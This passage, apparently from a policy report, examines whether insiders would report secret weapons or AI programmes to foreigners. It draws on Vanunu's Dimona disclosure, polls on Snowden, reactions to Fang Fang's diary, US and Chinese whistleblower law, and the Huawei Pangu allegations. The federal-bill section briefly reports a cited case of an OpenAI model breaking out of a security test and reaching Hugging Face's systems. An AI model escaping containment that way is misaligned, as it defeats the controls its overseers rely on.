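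The plant stood beside a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Israel had built the reactor with French help and started it in about 1964. American inspectors toured the site in the 1960s, but *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986) reported that Israel had buried the plutonium extraction works beneath a little-used building. Israeli officials would neither confirm nor deny that the country had nuclear weapons, a policy known as nuclear ambiguity.

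### Two nights in September

Vanunu worked at Dimona from November 1976 to October 1985, partly in the underground plant. He opposed Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon and campaigned for equal rights for its Arab citizens. Security staff questioned him three times in 1984, according to *40 years later* (Hall, 2026). He lost his job in layoffs in early 1985, but his trade union got it back. He then smuggled in a camera and took about sixty photographs on two consecutive nights that September.

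A closed society would probably have removed Vanunu from secret work much sooner. Kukliński kept his access to Warsaw Pact plans by seeming loyal, while Vanunu kept his partly because Israeli workers had a union that could challenge a dismissal. Vanunu could also travel abroad, which few Soviet weapons scientists could do.

In 2004 Vanunu told Al Jazeera that he had known the risk from the start and saw disclosure as a moral duty. He wanted Israel to dismantle its arsenal as a step towards a Middle East without nuclear weapons. Money was also involved. In Sydney he met Oscar Guerrero, a freelance journalist, who said the story could be worth up to $1 million, as much as Szilard had proposed to pay informants. Vanunu later wrote that he had meant to share the newspaper's payment with his church. Amnesty International (2016) reported that Frank Barnaby, a British physicist who questioned Vanunu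 for the newspaper, thought that "he seemed to be acting ideologically".

### How the Sunday Times checked the story

Peter Hounam of the *Sunday Times* flew to Australia and spent two weeks testing Vanunu's account before bringing him to London. The newspaper had recently published forged diaries of Adolf Hitler, and its executives feared another hoax. Barnaby, who had worked at Britain's own nuclear weapons laboratory, checked Vanunu's account for scientific errors and found none. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, studied the photographs and a transcript. A reporter went to Israel and found neighbours and university staff who recognised Vanunu.

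The checking made the story more reliable but gave Israel time to act. The newspaper showed some of the photographs to the Israeli embassy for a response. According to the American journalist Louis Toscano, Guerrero had already approached an Israeli consulate and offered to help find a "traitor". In early September two security officers visited Vanunu's brother in Beersheba, urged him to dissuade Vanunu from talking, and made him sign a promise to keep their visit secret.

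Vanunu disappeared days before publication. In *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam recalls that several executives wanted to delay or drop the story, while he argued that the disappearance added to the story. The editor, Andrew Neil, sided with him, and the newspaper published on 5 October 1986. An Israeli newspaper would have had to submit the article to the military censor.

### What the experts inferred

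The newspaper's scientists estimated that Israel had built between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times as many as people had thought. They believed Dimona produced 40 kg of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel’s Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, checked these figures by simulating the reactor. They describe broad agreement that Vanunu's information was genuine, but conclude that the 40 kg figure is most likely wrong.

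His testimony supports two different answers. He said that the plant cast nine "buttons" of plutonium a week, each weighing 130 grams, for about 34.6 weeks a year:

9 × 130 g × 34.6 ≈ 40 kg

He also described liquid that contained 0.175 grams of plutonium per litre and flowed at 20.9 litres an hour, day and night, for 242 days a year:

0.175 × 20.9 × 24 × 242 ≈ 21,200 g, or about 21 kg

The second answer fits the reactor's known design much better. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin suggest that some buttons may have contained plutonium that Israel was recycling from old weapons into new ones, and Vanunu could not have known this. At their lower rate, the reactor would have made about 390 kg of plutonium by the end of 1986. At the newspaper's implied 4 kg per weapon, that is enough for about 97 weapons, just below the newspaper's range.

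Even an honest technician with an excellent memory could therefore have led experts to overstate production by a factor of two, because he saw the metal but not where it came from. Inspectors could have settled the question by examining the plant's records, but outsiders had no access and were still arguing about it 35 years later.

### Rome and the secret trial

Israel's government wanted Vanunu back but did not want a quarrel with Britain. An agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, posed as an American tourist called "Cindy" and persuaded him to fly with her to Rome. On 30 September her colleagues overpowered him there, drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. He was still at sea when the article appeared. Israel did not admit holding him until November. On the way to court, he pressed his palm against the van's window to show reporters a message saying he had been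 hijacked in Rome.

Prosecutors charged Vanunu with treason, aggravated espionage and collecting secret information with intent to harm the state's security. The Jerusalem District Court tried him behind closed doors from August 1987. In March 1988 it sentenced him to 18 years in prison, counted from the date of his abduction, and in 1990 the Supreme Court rejected his appeal. The authorities kept him in solitary confinement for more than 11 years. Hall reports that an Israeli member of parliament said the security services, not a court, had ordered the isolation. Amnesty International has described the conditions as cruel, inhuman or degrading (Amnesty International, 2014).

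Israel could have treated Vanunu more harshly. The prosecutor chose not to seek the death penalty. Shabtai Shavit, a former head of the Mossad, said in 2004 that officials had considered killing Vanunu but rejected the idea because "Jews don't do that to other Jews".

### Restrictions after the sentence

Vanunu left prison on 21 April 2004 after serving his full term. Amnesty International (2010) reported that the authorities had considered detaining him without trial, but the attorney general rejected that as illegal. Officials instead barred him from leaving Israel or speaking to foreigners without permission. He may not go within 500 metres of an airport or border crossing, or within 90 metres of an embassy. Human Rights Watch (2004) said the planned restrictions violated due process.

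The High Court rejected his first challenge that July. The Washington Times (2004) quoted him on going abroad: "If Israel is a democracy, it should allow me to do it." He went back to prison for three months in 2010 for meeting foreigners. In 2015 he married a Norwegian professor, and Norway later agreed to let him live there with her, according to The Times of Israel's *Nuclear secrets-spiller Vanunu invited to live in Norway with his wife*. Israel did not let him go. In December 2019 the Supreme Court turned him down again, finding it almost certain that he would publish secret information if the restrictions were lifted.

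Vanunu himself announced the last renewal on public record, in July 2024. He wrote that he would post again only when he was free, and his account has since disappeared. In September 2026, Hall wrote that Vanunu still could not leave the country.

### What Israelis thought

Most Israelis already assumed that their country had the bomb before Vanunu's disclosure. In a poll about ten years earlier, 62 per cent were convinced that Israel had nuclear weapons and only 4 per cent believed it had none, according to MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986). In the same poll, 77 per cent thought Israel should get them if it didn't have them. Vanunu was therefore offering proof of something that most of the public suspected and wanted.

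When Vanunu was about to leave prison, *Haaretz* published a poll on his release, which an American embassy digest of the Israeli press summarised (Scoop's *Cablegate* (2004)). Of respondents, 47 per cent thought Israel should not release him yet, 44 per cent thought it should, and 9 per cent were undecided. If the sample was a typical 500 or so, the margin of error would be about four points, so either side could have been larger. A quarter would not have freed him at all if he posed a security threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli Held 17 Years for Treason Is Free, Defiant*.

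The poll did not ask whether he had been right to speak. Some of the 44 per cent may have considered him a traitor who had served his time, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported that most Israelis saw him as a traitor. Still, nearly half wanted to hold him beyond the end of his court-imposed sentence. His father changed his name in shame, according to Jewish Journal. Israel's very low power distance score would predict tolerance of someone who defied his superiors, but any such tolerance evidently did not extend to disclosing nuclear secrets to foreigners.

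### The arguments for and against him

The trial was secret and the government later released only censored extracts of the transcript, so the fullest public case against Vanunu comes from ministers and commentators. They argued that a small country with hostile neighbours needed the weapons to survive. Eytan Haber, who had worked close to the officials handling the affair, wrote in 2004 that Egypt and Jordan had made peace only because of Dimona. On this view, Vanunu had endangered the people he claimed to be informing. The *Jerusalem Post* also argued that he did not oppose nuclear weapons as such, because in 1981 he had protested against Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor.

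Tommy Lapid, the justice minister, defended the restrictions by saying Vanunu was "hell-bent to do as much harm as he can". This argument is about what Vanunu might do next, so it does not depend on whether he deserved his sentence.

Vanunu told his interrogators that he was neither a traitor nor a spy and had only wanted the world to know what was happening. His defenders say that citizens of a democracy cannot judge a nuclear policy that their government refuses to discuss. Ellsberg called him "the preeminent hero of the nuclear era". Others defended his freedom without endorsing what he did. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Israel Should Allow Vanunu to Emigrate*, the physicist Frank von Hippel and the federation's president accepted that he had broken Israeli law but urged Israel to let him leave the country. Amnesty argued that the restrictions punished him twice for one offence.

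Vanunu's defenders have the better argument on the narrower question of what secrets he still had. He last saw the plant in 1985, and some Israeli officials conceded in 2004 that 20-year-old technical details posed no real threat. He could still embarrass the government abroad, but that is a weak reason to confine him for more than twenty years after his sentence ended.

### What the disclosure changed

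The program continued. Satellite pictures from February 2021 show steam rising from Dimona's cooling towers. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think Israel may have made less plutonium after 1986, but they attribute this to Israel having enough for its weapons, not to the publicity.

Israel also kept its official policy. On the day the article appeared, Prime Minister Shimon Peres told his cabinet, "We will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the area." JTA's *Peres* (1986) described this as Israel's long-standing position, and Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

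Foreign governments had even less reason to react, because officials in Washington and London already knew much of what Vanunu revealed. American law restricts aid to countries that spread nuclear weapons, and Vanunu's supporters argue that Israel's silence helps the American and Israeli governments avoid the question of whether that law applies. By 2004 Western leaders were openly justifying Israel's nuclear program as insurance for a vulnerable country, the *Haaretz* correspondent Aluf Benn wrote in "The Triumph of Ambiguity". Norwegian documents released in 2008 indicate that Norway refused Vanunu asylum in 2004 partly out of friendship with Israel. An AI agreement that promised whistleblowers asylum would need to bind governments that might prefer to keep good relations with the accused state.

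The quality of public evidence did change. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, an article written soon afterwards, observed that the claims were not entirely new but now came from an identifiable witness. It added that Israel's haste to put him on trial indicated how seriously it took his story. The government's decision to abduct Vanunu had thus helped to establish him as a credible witness.

### No treaty to break

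Israel had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Israel's defenders stress this point, and the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs (2004) contrasted Israel with Iran, Iraq and Libya, which had signed the treaty and then sought weapons. Vanunu exposed a secret policy rather than a broken international commitment, and no inspectorate had a duty to receive his report or protect him.

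The case is only indirect evidence about how a democracy would treat someone who reported a treaty violation. A treaty like the one Clark and Sohn drafted would have given Vanunu a legal defence and other governments a reason to intervene. Some of the Israelis who condemned him might also have judged him differently if their government had promised not to build nuclear weapons. However, a state secretly breaking such a promise would have even more to hide.

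### What democracy did and did not alter

Democracy helped Vanunu more before he spoke out than afterwards. He could dissent at work, leave the country, and reach a newspaper that his government did not control. Afterwards he had lawyers and repeated hearings, and he lived to finish his sentence, whereas Iran hanged Shahram Amiri. But the courts never lifted the main restrictions on him, and his travel ban works much like China's exit bans. Russia, barely out of communism, dropped its case against Mirzayanov within a year and a half. Regime type does not reliably predict how severely a state will punish someone for exposing its weapons.

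Although Israel was a democracy, detailed proof of its nuclear program from an insider became public only about 22 years after the reactor started. Taiwan's project stayed secret for roughly as long under an authoritarian government. Journalists and foreign intelligence services had raised suspicions about Israel's program much earlier, as the sceptics would expect in an open society, but a rival that needed proof would have waited two decades.

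Vanunu's punishment may also have discouraged others. In 2021 Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin had no new information about how Dimona had operated since he left. Fear could explain this, but so could tighter security or the loyalty of staff who believed that the weapons protected their families.

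## Public attitudes to people who inform foreigners

Vanunu and Chang Hsien-yi both told foreigners about weapons that many of their compatriots wanted. Their critics may have objected to the harm to the weapons programs, the disclosure to foreigners, or both. If people mainly object to disclosure to foreigners, they might condemn an engineer who told inspectors about a secret AI program even if they disliked the program.

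### American opinion of Edward Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave secret documents to journalists, who published stories based on them in the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, and the *Washington Post*. The first stories revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records. Later ones described its spying on foreigners, including the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. Snowden fled to Hong Kong and then to Russia, where he still lives.

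The table shows what Americans thought of Edward Snowden's leaks and of an earlier one by Chelsea Manning, an army analyst who gave American diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, a website run by an Australian, Julian Assange. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted*, Pew Research Center (2013, 2014) and Common Dreams (2014).

| Leak and date of poll | Served the public interest | Harmed it | Favour prosecution |
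|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, December 2010 | 29% | 53% | not given |
| Snowden, 12–16 June 2013 | 49% | 44% | 54% |
| Snowden, 30 October–6 November 2013 | 34% | 55% | not given |
| Snowden, January 2014 | 45% | 43% | 56% |

Americans viewed Snowden's first disclosures much more favourably than the cables. Manning's use of a foreign website may have counted against her, but the subjects also differed, since the cables concerned diplomacy and Snowden's disclosures concerned Americans' own phones. *Whistleblowing or Leaking?* (2020), by Michael Touchton and colleagues, examines American opinion of all three people, but comparing real cases cannot isolate the effect of who received the information.

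Americans' approval of Snowden's leaks fell by 15 points between June and November. The November poll began a week after news broke that the NSA had tapped Merkel's phone, so they may have approved less of leaks about spying on foreigners. Approval had mostly recovered by January, after a federal judge ruled that the phone records program was probably unconstitutional. Other events could also explain both changes.

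Many Americans who disliked the surveillance still wanted Snowden punished. In YouGov's *Poll Results* (2014), also from January, 58 per cent called the collection of phone records an unnecessary intrusion. If that poll and the one on prosecution both represent the public accurately, at least 14 per cent of Americans opposed the program and wanted to prosecute Snowden.

People who leak only to the domestic press may also be condemned. According to Rasmussen Reports' *53% Say Media Leaks Are Act of Treason*, 53 per cent of likely voters agreed in May 2017 that leaking classified information to the media was treason, and 30 per cent disagreed. The question, given in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2017), did not mention foreigners. Among Republicans 73 per cent agreed, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats, when many leaks were embarrassing a Republican president. In June 2013, under a Democratic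 president, 59 per cent of each party had favoured prosecuting Snowden.

### Snowden abroad

The American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers have represented Snowden, commissioned an online poll in ten countries in February 2015. ACLU's *Edward Snowden Survey* (2015) gives opinions only for people aged 18 to 34. The first column below covers those who had heard of him, and the others show whether young people thought his actions had done more to help or hurt their own country's security.

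| Country | Positive opinion of Snowden | Helped security | Hurt security |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56% | 29% | 36% |
| New Zealand | 62% | 25% | 24% |
| Britain | 64% | 27% | 24% |
| Australia | 69% | 21% | 25% |
| Canada | 73% | 34% | 20% |
| Netherlands | 78% | 37% | 18% |
| France | 81% | 43% | 17% |
| Spain | 84% | 46% | 13% |
| Germany | 85% | 58% | 16% |
| Italy | 86% | 42% | 16% |

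Edward Snowden was least popular in the five countries of the Five Eyes, an alliance whose intelligence agencies share what they collect. The documents he leaked exposed secrets of all five. Positive opinions of him averaged 65 per cent there and 83 per cent in the other five countries surveyed. This suggests that people judge a leaker more harshly when the secrets belong to their own side, although the Five Eyes countries also share a language and much of their news.

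The American figure would have been lower if older people had been included. That April, US News reported that only 36 per cent of American adults of all ages who knew of Snowden had a positive opinion of him. In June 2013, people under 30 were also the only age group in which a clear majority thought the leak served the public interest.

Gratitude from people the NSA had spied on can explain only part of Snowden's popularity. Amnesty International UK's *New poll shows strong global opposition to USA's mass surveillance programme* reported that 81 per cent of Germans and 80 per cent of Brazilians opposed American surveillance of phone and internet use, after learning that the agency had monitored their leaders. Only 56 per cent of the French opposed it, soon after terrorists had attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, yet young French people liked Snowden almost as much as young Germans did.

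There is little evidence of Chinese public attitudes to Snowden. While he was in Hong Kong, he told the *South China Morning Post* that the NSA had hacked computers there and on the mainland. In a poll for the newspaper, about half of Hong Kong residents opposed handing him over to the United States and 18 per cent supported it. In Beijing, the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised him for tearing off Washington's "sanctimonious mask". No representative poll of mainland opinion seems to have been published. Even a favourable poll would not show what people there thought of whistleblowing, because Snowden had exposed a rival government.

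### Experiments on the audience

Psychologists have isolated the effect of a foreign audience by keeping the criticism the same and changing who hears it. Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, found that people thought it less appropriate for members of their own group to criticise the group in front of outsiders. In the second of two experiments in *Keeping it to Ourselves* (2005), people were more upset by a member's criticism, and thought less of the speaker, when the audience came from another group. The critics in these studies revealed no secrets and faced no prosecution, so the experiments show only that an outside audience can cause resentment by itself.

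People may also be suspicious of the motives of someone who informs foreigners. Brotzeller (2025) argues that whistleblowing is ambiguous, so people guess at the whistleblower's motives and judge their character accordingly. Someone who tells a regulator might want the wrongdoing to stop, while someone who tells a rival government might want money or asylum.

Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe whistleblowing as an act that looks like justice from one side and betrayal from the other. How people see it may depend on which group they have in mind. In three studies with 929 participants, van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) found that thinking more abstractly made people more willing to blow the whistle, particularly when loyalty was prominent. They reason that the group harmed by a report is usually smaller than the one that benefits, such as society at large. For a treaty violation,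 the smaller group would be the nation and the larger one mankind. Melman's campaign to teach people that disarmament served everyone relied on getting them to think of the larger group, but most people probably feel much less attached to mankind than to their own society.

No published experiment appears to compare a regulator, the domestic press, the foreign press, a foreign government and an international body as recipients of the same state secret. In *National Security Whistleblowing*, Joseph (2018) registered a related experiment on how the law affects what the public believes about national security whistleblowers. He argues that the state cannot easily check whistleblowers' claims, so it cannot reward only the honest ones. Harsh punishment can then encourage honesty, presumably because few people would risk prison for a story they had made up. If he is right, an agreement that protected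 every informant would make the public less likely to believe them, unless inspectors could confirm what they said.

### Fang Fang's diary

Wang Fang, a prize-winning novelist who writes as Fang Fang, began posting a diary from Wuhan on 25 January 2020, two days after the government locked down the city. She described daily life and grief and sometimes criticised local officials. Censors removed some entries, but millions of people read the diary, and many admired it. In April online shops began advertising English and German editions. Lau and Xie reported in *Coronavirus* that people called her a traitor after learning of the translations.

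Fang Fang was not a whistleblower in the usual sense, because she revealed no secrets and her Wuhan diary was already public. This makes the reaction to the English edition more informative, since the same text by the same author was reaching a new audience. The essay *Wuhan Diary*, which discusses that edition, describes leftists' accusation that she was "handing a knife" to foreigners. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese writer faces backlash for Wuhan Diary* (2020) quotes one person who accused her of giving Western countries ammunition and another who asked how much she had sold the diary for. She had promised her earnings from the English edition to charities in Wuhan. She said she had received death threats.

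The audience had changed, and by April the American and Chinese governments were also openly blaming each other for the pandemic. China Digital Times notes that nationalists had criticised her even before the translations, which intensified the attacks. Koetse's *From "Voice of the People" to "Traitor of China"* presents her as an ally during the lockdown who became a traitor once the pandemic turned political. An AI agreement between rivals would need insiders to speak out during similar tension.

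### Was the anger spontaneous?

Official and commercial accounts helped spread the anger. WHYNOT's *"State-backed" Online Abuse* describes how this happened, though the magazine is linked to Radio Free Asia and so has American government funding. On 8 April Hu Xijin, then editor of the state-run *Global Times*, wrote that the diary's American publication smelled "a little fishy". A nationalist blogger with over six million followers attacked the diary the same day, and a state news site accused its American publisher of bad intentions. Such attacks attract readers, which helps bloggers and websites sell advertising and goods.

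Censorship then protected the attackers from replies. In July the diary's American translator, Michael Berry, posted an interview defending it, which received more than 300,000 views before disappearing two or three hours later. Xie reported in *Coronavirus journal Wuhan Diary continues to upset Chinese nationalists* that at least two academics were under investigation for supporting Fang Fang. The material that remained online therefore made opinion look more hostile than it was, but WHYNOT's timeline does not show how many people would have been angry without encouragement.

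*COVID-19 and the Wuhan Diary* (Wang and Rieger, 2022) reports a survey of Chinese people living in Germany, conducted in May and August 2020, in which 112 people answered questions about the diary. About 62 per cent agreed that "anti-China forces" could use the diary, but only 25 per cent disliked it, while 17 per cent liked it and the rest were neutral. Three-quarters thought society could not improve without open discussion of its problems.

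These Chinese respondents lived under German law, so fear of the Chinese state is a weaker explanation for their worry about foreigners than it would be in Wuhan. But they were still exposed to Chinese media, since 77 per cent got news from WeChat. Wang and Rieger recruited people partly through Confucius Institutes, which Beijing supports, and most were young and highly educated, so the sample cannot represent Chinese people in Germany, let alone those in China.

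*On the varieties of national attachment* explains the distinction political psychologists draw between blind patriotism, which rejects criticism of the country, and constructive patriotism, which welcomes criticism meant to improve it. In their survey, Wang and Rieger measured blind patriotism by asking whether people should fight for China "whether it is right or wrong", and about 30 per cent agreed. Those who agreed rated the diary lower, but the link disappeared once the analysis controlled for respondents' beliefs about the diary's accuracy and the origin of the virus.

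Patriots may have first decided the diary was untrue and then disliked it for that reason. They may also have disliked it first and then looked for reasons to doubt it, and a single survey cannot establish the order. But if patriots do begin by disbelieving such reports, many would not have to choose between their country and a treaty, because they could deny the violation. Inspectors would then need evidence that the public could check, as well as an informant's word.

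### Does nationalism deter equally everywhere?

People who expect insider reporting to work equally well everywhere could argue that nationalism, at least, discourages it on both sides of a rivalry. Most Americans wanted Snowden prosecuted, nearly half of Israelis wanted to keep Vanunu in prison after his sentence, and Chinese nationalists called Fang Fang a traitor over the translation of her diary. An engineer in any of these countries who reported wrongdoing to foreigners could expect many compatriots to condemn her for helping a rival.

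A common argument is that the public can defend an insider who informs foreigners only in an open society. Snowden's supporters in the United States included the left-wing film-maker Michael Moore and the conservative commentator Glenn Beck. The newspapers that published his documents won a Pulitzer Prize, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records. In China, people who defended the writer Fang Fang risked their careers. An insider needs lawyers, editors and friends who can support her safely, even if most of the public does not.

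The Chinese public can also defend a whistleblower, as it did Li Wenliang, but he had warned only Chinese colleagues, and the country's leaders could blame local police for reprimanding him. The leaders would be much less likely to tolerate public support for someone who had exposed their own program to foreigners.

The American public's support also had limits. Snowden still faces charges under the Espionage Act, and he became a Russian citizen in 2022. He had so many defenders partly because the program he exposed affected ordinary Americans. A covert AI program might harm nobody at home and offer an advantage over China, so a person who disclosed it would be in a position more like Vanunu's. Nationalism probably deters insiders in both kinds of society, but those in an open society have a better chance of finding allies, especially when the secret program harms that society's own citizens.

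### Would an international inspectorate count as foreign?

People who promised in the 1958 poll to report violations to an international office had no record to judge it by, because the office did not exist. Some suspicion of real inspectorates has been justified. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran accused the IAEA of helping to justify the attacks, and its parliament voted to suspend cooperation.

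An AI inspectorate would probably seem more foreign if it passed reports straight to the rival, as Portnoy suggested. It might seem less foreign if people could report to an office in their own country, staffed partly by compatriots, and if national law required them to report. These measures would not help much if the government later called the inspectors spies.

Researchers could test these ideas by describing an engineer who reveals a forbidden AI project and randomly varying whom she tells: a regulator, a domestic newspaper, a foreign newspaper, the rival government or an international inspectorate. In half the versions, a treaty would require reporting. Each country would need roughly 4,000 respondents, about 400 for each of the ten versions. They could say whether the state should prosecute her and whether they would work with her again, which matters more to an engineer than whether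 strangers call her a hero. In China, fear would still distort the answers about prosecution. Asking Chinese respondents about an engineer in an invented country might reduce that distortion, but it would also remove the national loyalty the experiment is meant to measure.

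## AI employees in the United States and China: what they can report and to whom

If an engineer discovered a forbidden AI project, the people she could legally tell would depend on her country, her job and whether the project is classified. American law has begun to protect AI staff who warn US authorities. China invites reports of many offences but appears to have no protections specifically for people who build AI models.

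### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, the only companies publicly known to qualify were OpenAI and xAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, though others may have qualified without saying so.

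Any employee of these companies is protected when reporting a violation of the law, such as a failure to tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents, are also protected when reporting dangers that don't involve a violation. The institute notes that this group could include a large share of a company's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

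The danger must also be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An employee who feared that a human hacker would use the model for an equally destructive attack would not qualify.

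The California law published by FindLaw protects covered employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority over them or authority to investigate. It does not mention newspapers or foreign bodies. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

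California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue. Contractors, who often test models for dangers, generally have no protection. Employees' relatives generally have none either, which matters in the San Francisco area because both partners in a couple often work in AI. Early drafts of the law covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

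The law's definition of catastrophic risk, also published by FindLaw, excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". So an employee who feared a secret military model would have to show that the government's project was illegal, no matter how dangerous it was.

### The federal bill

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would protect staff who warn the government or their own company of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap in existing protections with an OpenAI model that broke out of a security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI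 models. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned the government.

Under the bill, staff who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, but they would get no reward for reporting. The bill also covers reports of security lapses that could let foreigners obtain AI technology. An engineer who gave a foreign inspector details of a secret model would be causing the kind of leak that the bill encourages her colleagues to report.

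Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate technology companies, so the proposal may well return.

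Congress could also weaken California's protection without mentioning whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing certain duties on AI developers, including incident reporting. California employees would then have fewer violations to report. However, according to a summary that one of the bill's sponsors published in November, more protective state laws would stand.

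### What American companies tolerate

American AI staff often criticise their industry in public. On 28 July 2026, employees of several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

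*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list with 1,134 signatories from the first day. Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. At least ten of the other 18 worked for Thinking Machines, Inherent, Microsoft or Amazon, which are all American or British companies, so at most eight could have worked for a Chinese company, and there is no sign that any did. The lack of known signatories from Chinese companies is weak evidence of fear in China, because Chinese employees had little reason to sign a request to the American government.

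The statement is also weak evidence that American companies tolerate whistleblowing, because it revealed no secrets and was signed by Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter of the signatories, signed anonymously. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have worried about their careers.

Staff have also criticised the government directly. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter accusing officials of pressing AI companies to abandon ethical limits on military work, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The dispute was already public. An employee with classified knowledge could sign the same letter but could not lawfully disclose that knowledge in it.

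Employees who criticize their company can still risk losing money or their jobs. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the decision. Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation is very hard to prove in such a case.

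Chinese AI leaders have occasionally signed international warnings. In October 2025, Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found no signatories from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, but also none from the American companies Meta and xAI. Zhang's signature shows that the head of a Chinese company could endorse a foreign campaign about AI in general, but not that his engineers could describe a particular project.

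### Travel and secrecy in China

Chinese AI researchers may have trouble meeting foreigners. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans before leaving and, after returning, to say whom they had met. *The Information*, an American technology publication, reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and covered only prominent people or a single company, so they do not show that most Chinese AI engineers face such limits.

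China's exit law lets the authorities bar any citizen who might harm national security or interests from leaving the country, whether or not that person handles state secrets. A researcher who has reported nothing could lose her passport, and without it she couldn't make the kind of foreign trip that Pasechnik used to reach an embassy.

China's AI rules give employees who report wrongdoing little protection. The 2023 measures on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content) let users complain to the authorities about services that break the rules, but do not protect developers' staff. Scholars have drafted comprehensive AI laws, but the drafts have no legal force. Policy that is not specific to AI offers insiders more support. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to create systems for "whistleblowers" and to reward and strictly protect people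 who exposed serious violations.

China's 2021 Data Security Law lets anyone report violations of it to the authorities, who must keep the person's identity confidential. But it prohibits giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval.

### The Pangu account

In July 2025 someone who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models accused the company of passing off other companies' AI as its own. *INSIDE AI #16*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, describes how a research group called HonestAGI had just compared one of those models with one from Alibaba. The group found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' parameters, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Similar models usually score no more than 0.7. The result suggested that Huawei had started from Alibaba's model, though a correlation alone cannot prove it.

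The anonymous author posted a long account in Chinese on GitHub, an American website where programmers share code. The author alleged that one Huawei team had repeatedly taken trained models from competitors, first Alibaba and then DeepSeek, and presented them as its own work. The author had heard from colleagues that the team trained on bad data to hide the model's origin. Meanwhile, another team with less access to computing power had struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's own chips.

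The author feared for their safety and their family's, and wrote that if they disappeared, readers should regard it as a sacrifice for truth and for Chinese AI. They had some reason to fear Huawei. Police in Shenzhen had held Li Hongyuan, a former employee, for 251 days after the company accused him of extortion in a dispute over severance pay. Prosecutors released him in 2019 for lack of evidence.

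Huawei denied that it had built its model by further training another company's. It acknowledged using some open-source code but said this was normal practice and that it had complied with the licences. Huawei was replying to HonestAGI before the anonymous account appeared, so its statement did not address the insider's specific claims. The insider does not appear to have been publicly identified, and outsiders have not confirmed the account.

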